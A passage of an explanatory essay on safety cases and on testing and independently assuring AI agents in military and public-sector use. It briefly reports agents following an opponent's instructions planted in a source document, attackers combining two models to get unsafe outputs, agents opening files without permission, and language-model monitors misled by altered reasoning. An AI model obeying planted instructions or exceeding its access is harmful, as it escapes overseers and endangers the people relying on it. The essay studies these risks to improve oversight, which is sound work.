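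Bruxelles2 (2009), a defence news site, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. Thirty years of successful flying is evidence about the aircraft when it was younger, but old seals and pipes can fail in new ways. *Zen and Safety Cases*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), lists ignoring age among the faults of military safety cases, along with obscure language, too little input from operators and audits that examined only the process.

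Independent review may not be enough to answer the objection. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge, and that the Nimrod Review criticised both the ministry and QinetiQ for failing to ask intelligent questions. A reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to find faults, and a contract that doesn't reward quick approval.

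Another safeguard is to record doubts alongside the claims, including doubts that nobody has answered. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least change how authors see the document. For the shuttle, the doubt about low sun would stay open until the team had winter data or the city had restricted the service. Authors can fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer, so reviewers should add their own, and the official should read the unanswered ones first.

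A named person should also be responsible for the residual risk. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave says that many of his 84 recommendations concerned clearer responsibility. An official who has to accept in writing that a system may fail once every 500 days has a personal reason to ask how the team got that figure. But if she can't delay the launch, her signature mainly determines who gets blamed. Ben Green makes the same complaint about human overseers.

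These safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Abolishing assurance cases wouldn't remove it either, because developers would still want approval and reviewers would have no written argument to challenge. Shorter cases would help. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the review's six principles for risk cases, which include making them succinct and easy to understand.

### Why AI agents weaken the argument

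The city can answer the doubt about low sun because the shuttle stays much the same from month to month. Such an argument is harder to make for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses which tools and sources to use. In June 2026, the US Department of War promised rigorous testing when it announced Agent Network, a programme in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

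Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests could support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rely on eight assumptions about the system under test that hold less well for agents.

| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiable | They can describe the possible behaviour in advance; they can describe the inputs; the set of connected tools and systems is fixed |
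| Stable | Repeated trials sample the same process; evidence stays valid until someone declares a change; the goal stays the same |
| Composable | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole |
| Supervisable | A person understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it |

A system is specifiable if testers can divide its possible behaviour into classes and test examples from each. Suppose an agent proposes moving two military units. One repairs vehicles and can safely change bases. The other protects the main force, and the agent wants to move it an hour before an attack. A tester who classes both moves as "unit reassignments" may test only the harmless one. The agent can also choose a source that testers never supplied and may follow an opponent's instructions in a document from that source.

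Stability fails partly because each step affects the next. An agent that takes 50 steps to write a plan and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time would complete only 36 per cent of plans without a mistake, if errors were independent. But an early mistake often leads to others, so testers can't rely on that calculation and have to run the whole task repeatedly.

Memory causes a different kind of instability. Suppose an agent maintains a map of ships for officers who work in shifts. It stores its own guesses alongside radar observations, and the next officer can't tell them apart. The stored guesses affect what the agent does later, but the software version hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new test.

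Composability matters when several agents share a task. One agent might plan supplies, another air strikes and a third surveillance. Each plan can be sound on its own even if the three assume different troop positions, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker using either of two models alone got unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time, but 43 per cent when combining them.

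An officer supervising an agent needs time to judge its proposals. If it proposes 60 changes an hour, she has a minute for each. If a battle doubles that rate, she has 30 seconds, when mistakes matter most. Her approval rate alone won't show whether she is still checking the proposals, so testers need to record which ones she rejects and why.

### Narrow claims that expire

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices can't support a broad claim such as "this agent plans operations safely". They think narrower claims are possible if the necessary methods mature. For example, a developer might claim that an agent planning sea searches in one region, using five named data sources, never sends an order without an officer's approval. Conventional software could enforce this by blocking any unapproved order when the agent tries to send it. The software couldn't determine whether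 the search plan was good, so that would need separate evidence.

That evidence should cover an agent's steps as well as its final answer, since an agent can produce an acceptable plan after reading files it had no permission to open. Language models can help review the records of these steps, but their judgements are unreliable. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions, and the models' false positives rose by up to 90 per cent. Testers should compare a model's judgements with those of human experts before relying on it.

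The evidence should also have an expiry date. The developer might have to repeat the tests every month, and sooner if someone adds a data source or the agent's behaviour changes. Testers can detect such a change by keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent, giving it a sample of live tasks and comparing its decisions with those of the agent in use. The comparison is useful only if they know how much two runs of the same agent normally differ. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this variation.

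Monthly testing may be practical when a computer can score the results. The 299 error-free runs needed to support a 1 per cent limit on the error rate would take about 100 hours at 20 minutes each, and ten computers could complete them overnight. If an officer has to read every plan, the agency will have to accept a weaker claim. Narrow claims also reduce the agent's value, because commanders want agents partly to handle situations that nobody specified.

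The review covers only public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, without testing any agents themselves. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

They also did not assess how to show that people can supervise agents, because this requires studies of human performance, which were outside their review. This gap is serious because governments routinely promise human oversight. Trials with planted errors could fill part of it, but an officer's success at catching one agent's errors may be weak evidence of how well she will do after that agent's memory has changed, so this evidence would need an expiry date too.

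### Who can be independent

Someone other than the developer should check these claims, but the developer often holds the model, the training data and the test results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for outside reviewers and defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition could include a colleague from another department, who would have better access than an outsider but might report to the same boss.

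The reviewer interviews people ranging from senior managers to those the system affects, and collects the data, code, models and documents. She then grades the process and its outcomes at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade is for inadequate access, which is sensible because it prevents a developer from improving its grade by withholding the worst results.

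Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems that were not in live use. They interviewed four employees about a business document labelling tool that a large company had abandoned, and seven people about a housing assistance allocation tool that a public agency was still testing. The interviews exposed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool despite little evidence that it was feasible, and a designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". A prospective user of the housing tool had no way to get concrete information about its effects on people.

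However, the researchers collected no data, model results or documentation for either system. A reviewer who applied their grades strictly could hardly have given either system anything above the lowest grade. The pilots show that outsiders can use interviews to learn a lot about why a project went wrong, but they don't show that outsiders can establish how often its system makes mistakes. The researchers also interviewed nobody who needed housing.

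Developers have little reason to volunteer for such reviews. Kim and colleagues also asked six experts about the process, and one, a lawyer at a large automotive company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. A reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest, because they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Kim and colleagues' research received funding from PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, and from the US standards agency NIST.

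An agency can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing and paying the reviewer itself. The reviewer should be able to run her own secret test cases on the version that staff will use. If she can only query the model on the developer's computers, she needs a way to confirm that it is the same version. She should also choose which logs to examine and report any access the developer refused. The agency should put these rights in the contract, because it will have much less bargaining power after it buys the system.

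The official who accepts the residual risk should decide whether to release the system, after seeing the reviewer's unresolved doubts. The reviewer shouldn't make this decision, because she would later have to judge evidence about her own choice and might be slow to recognise that it was wrong.
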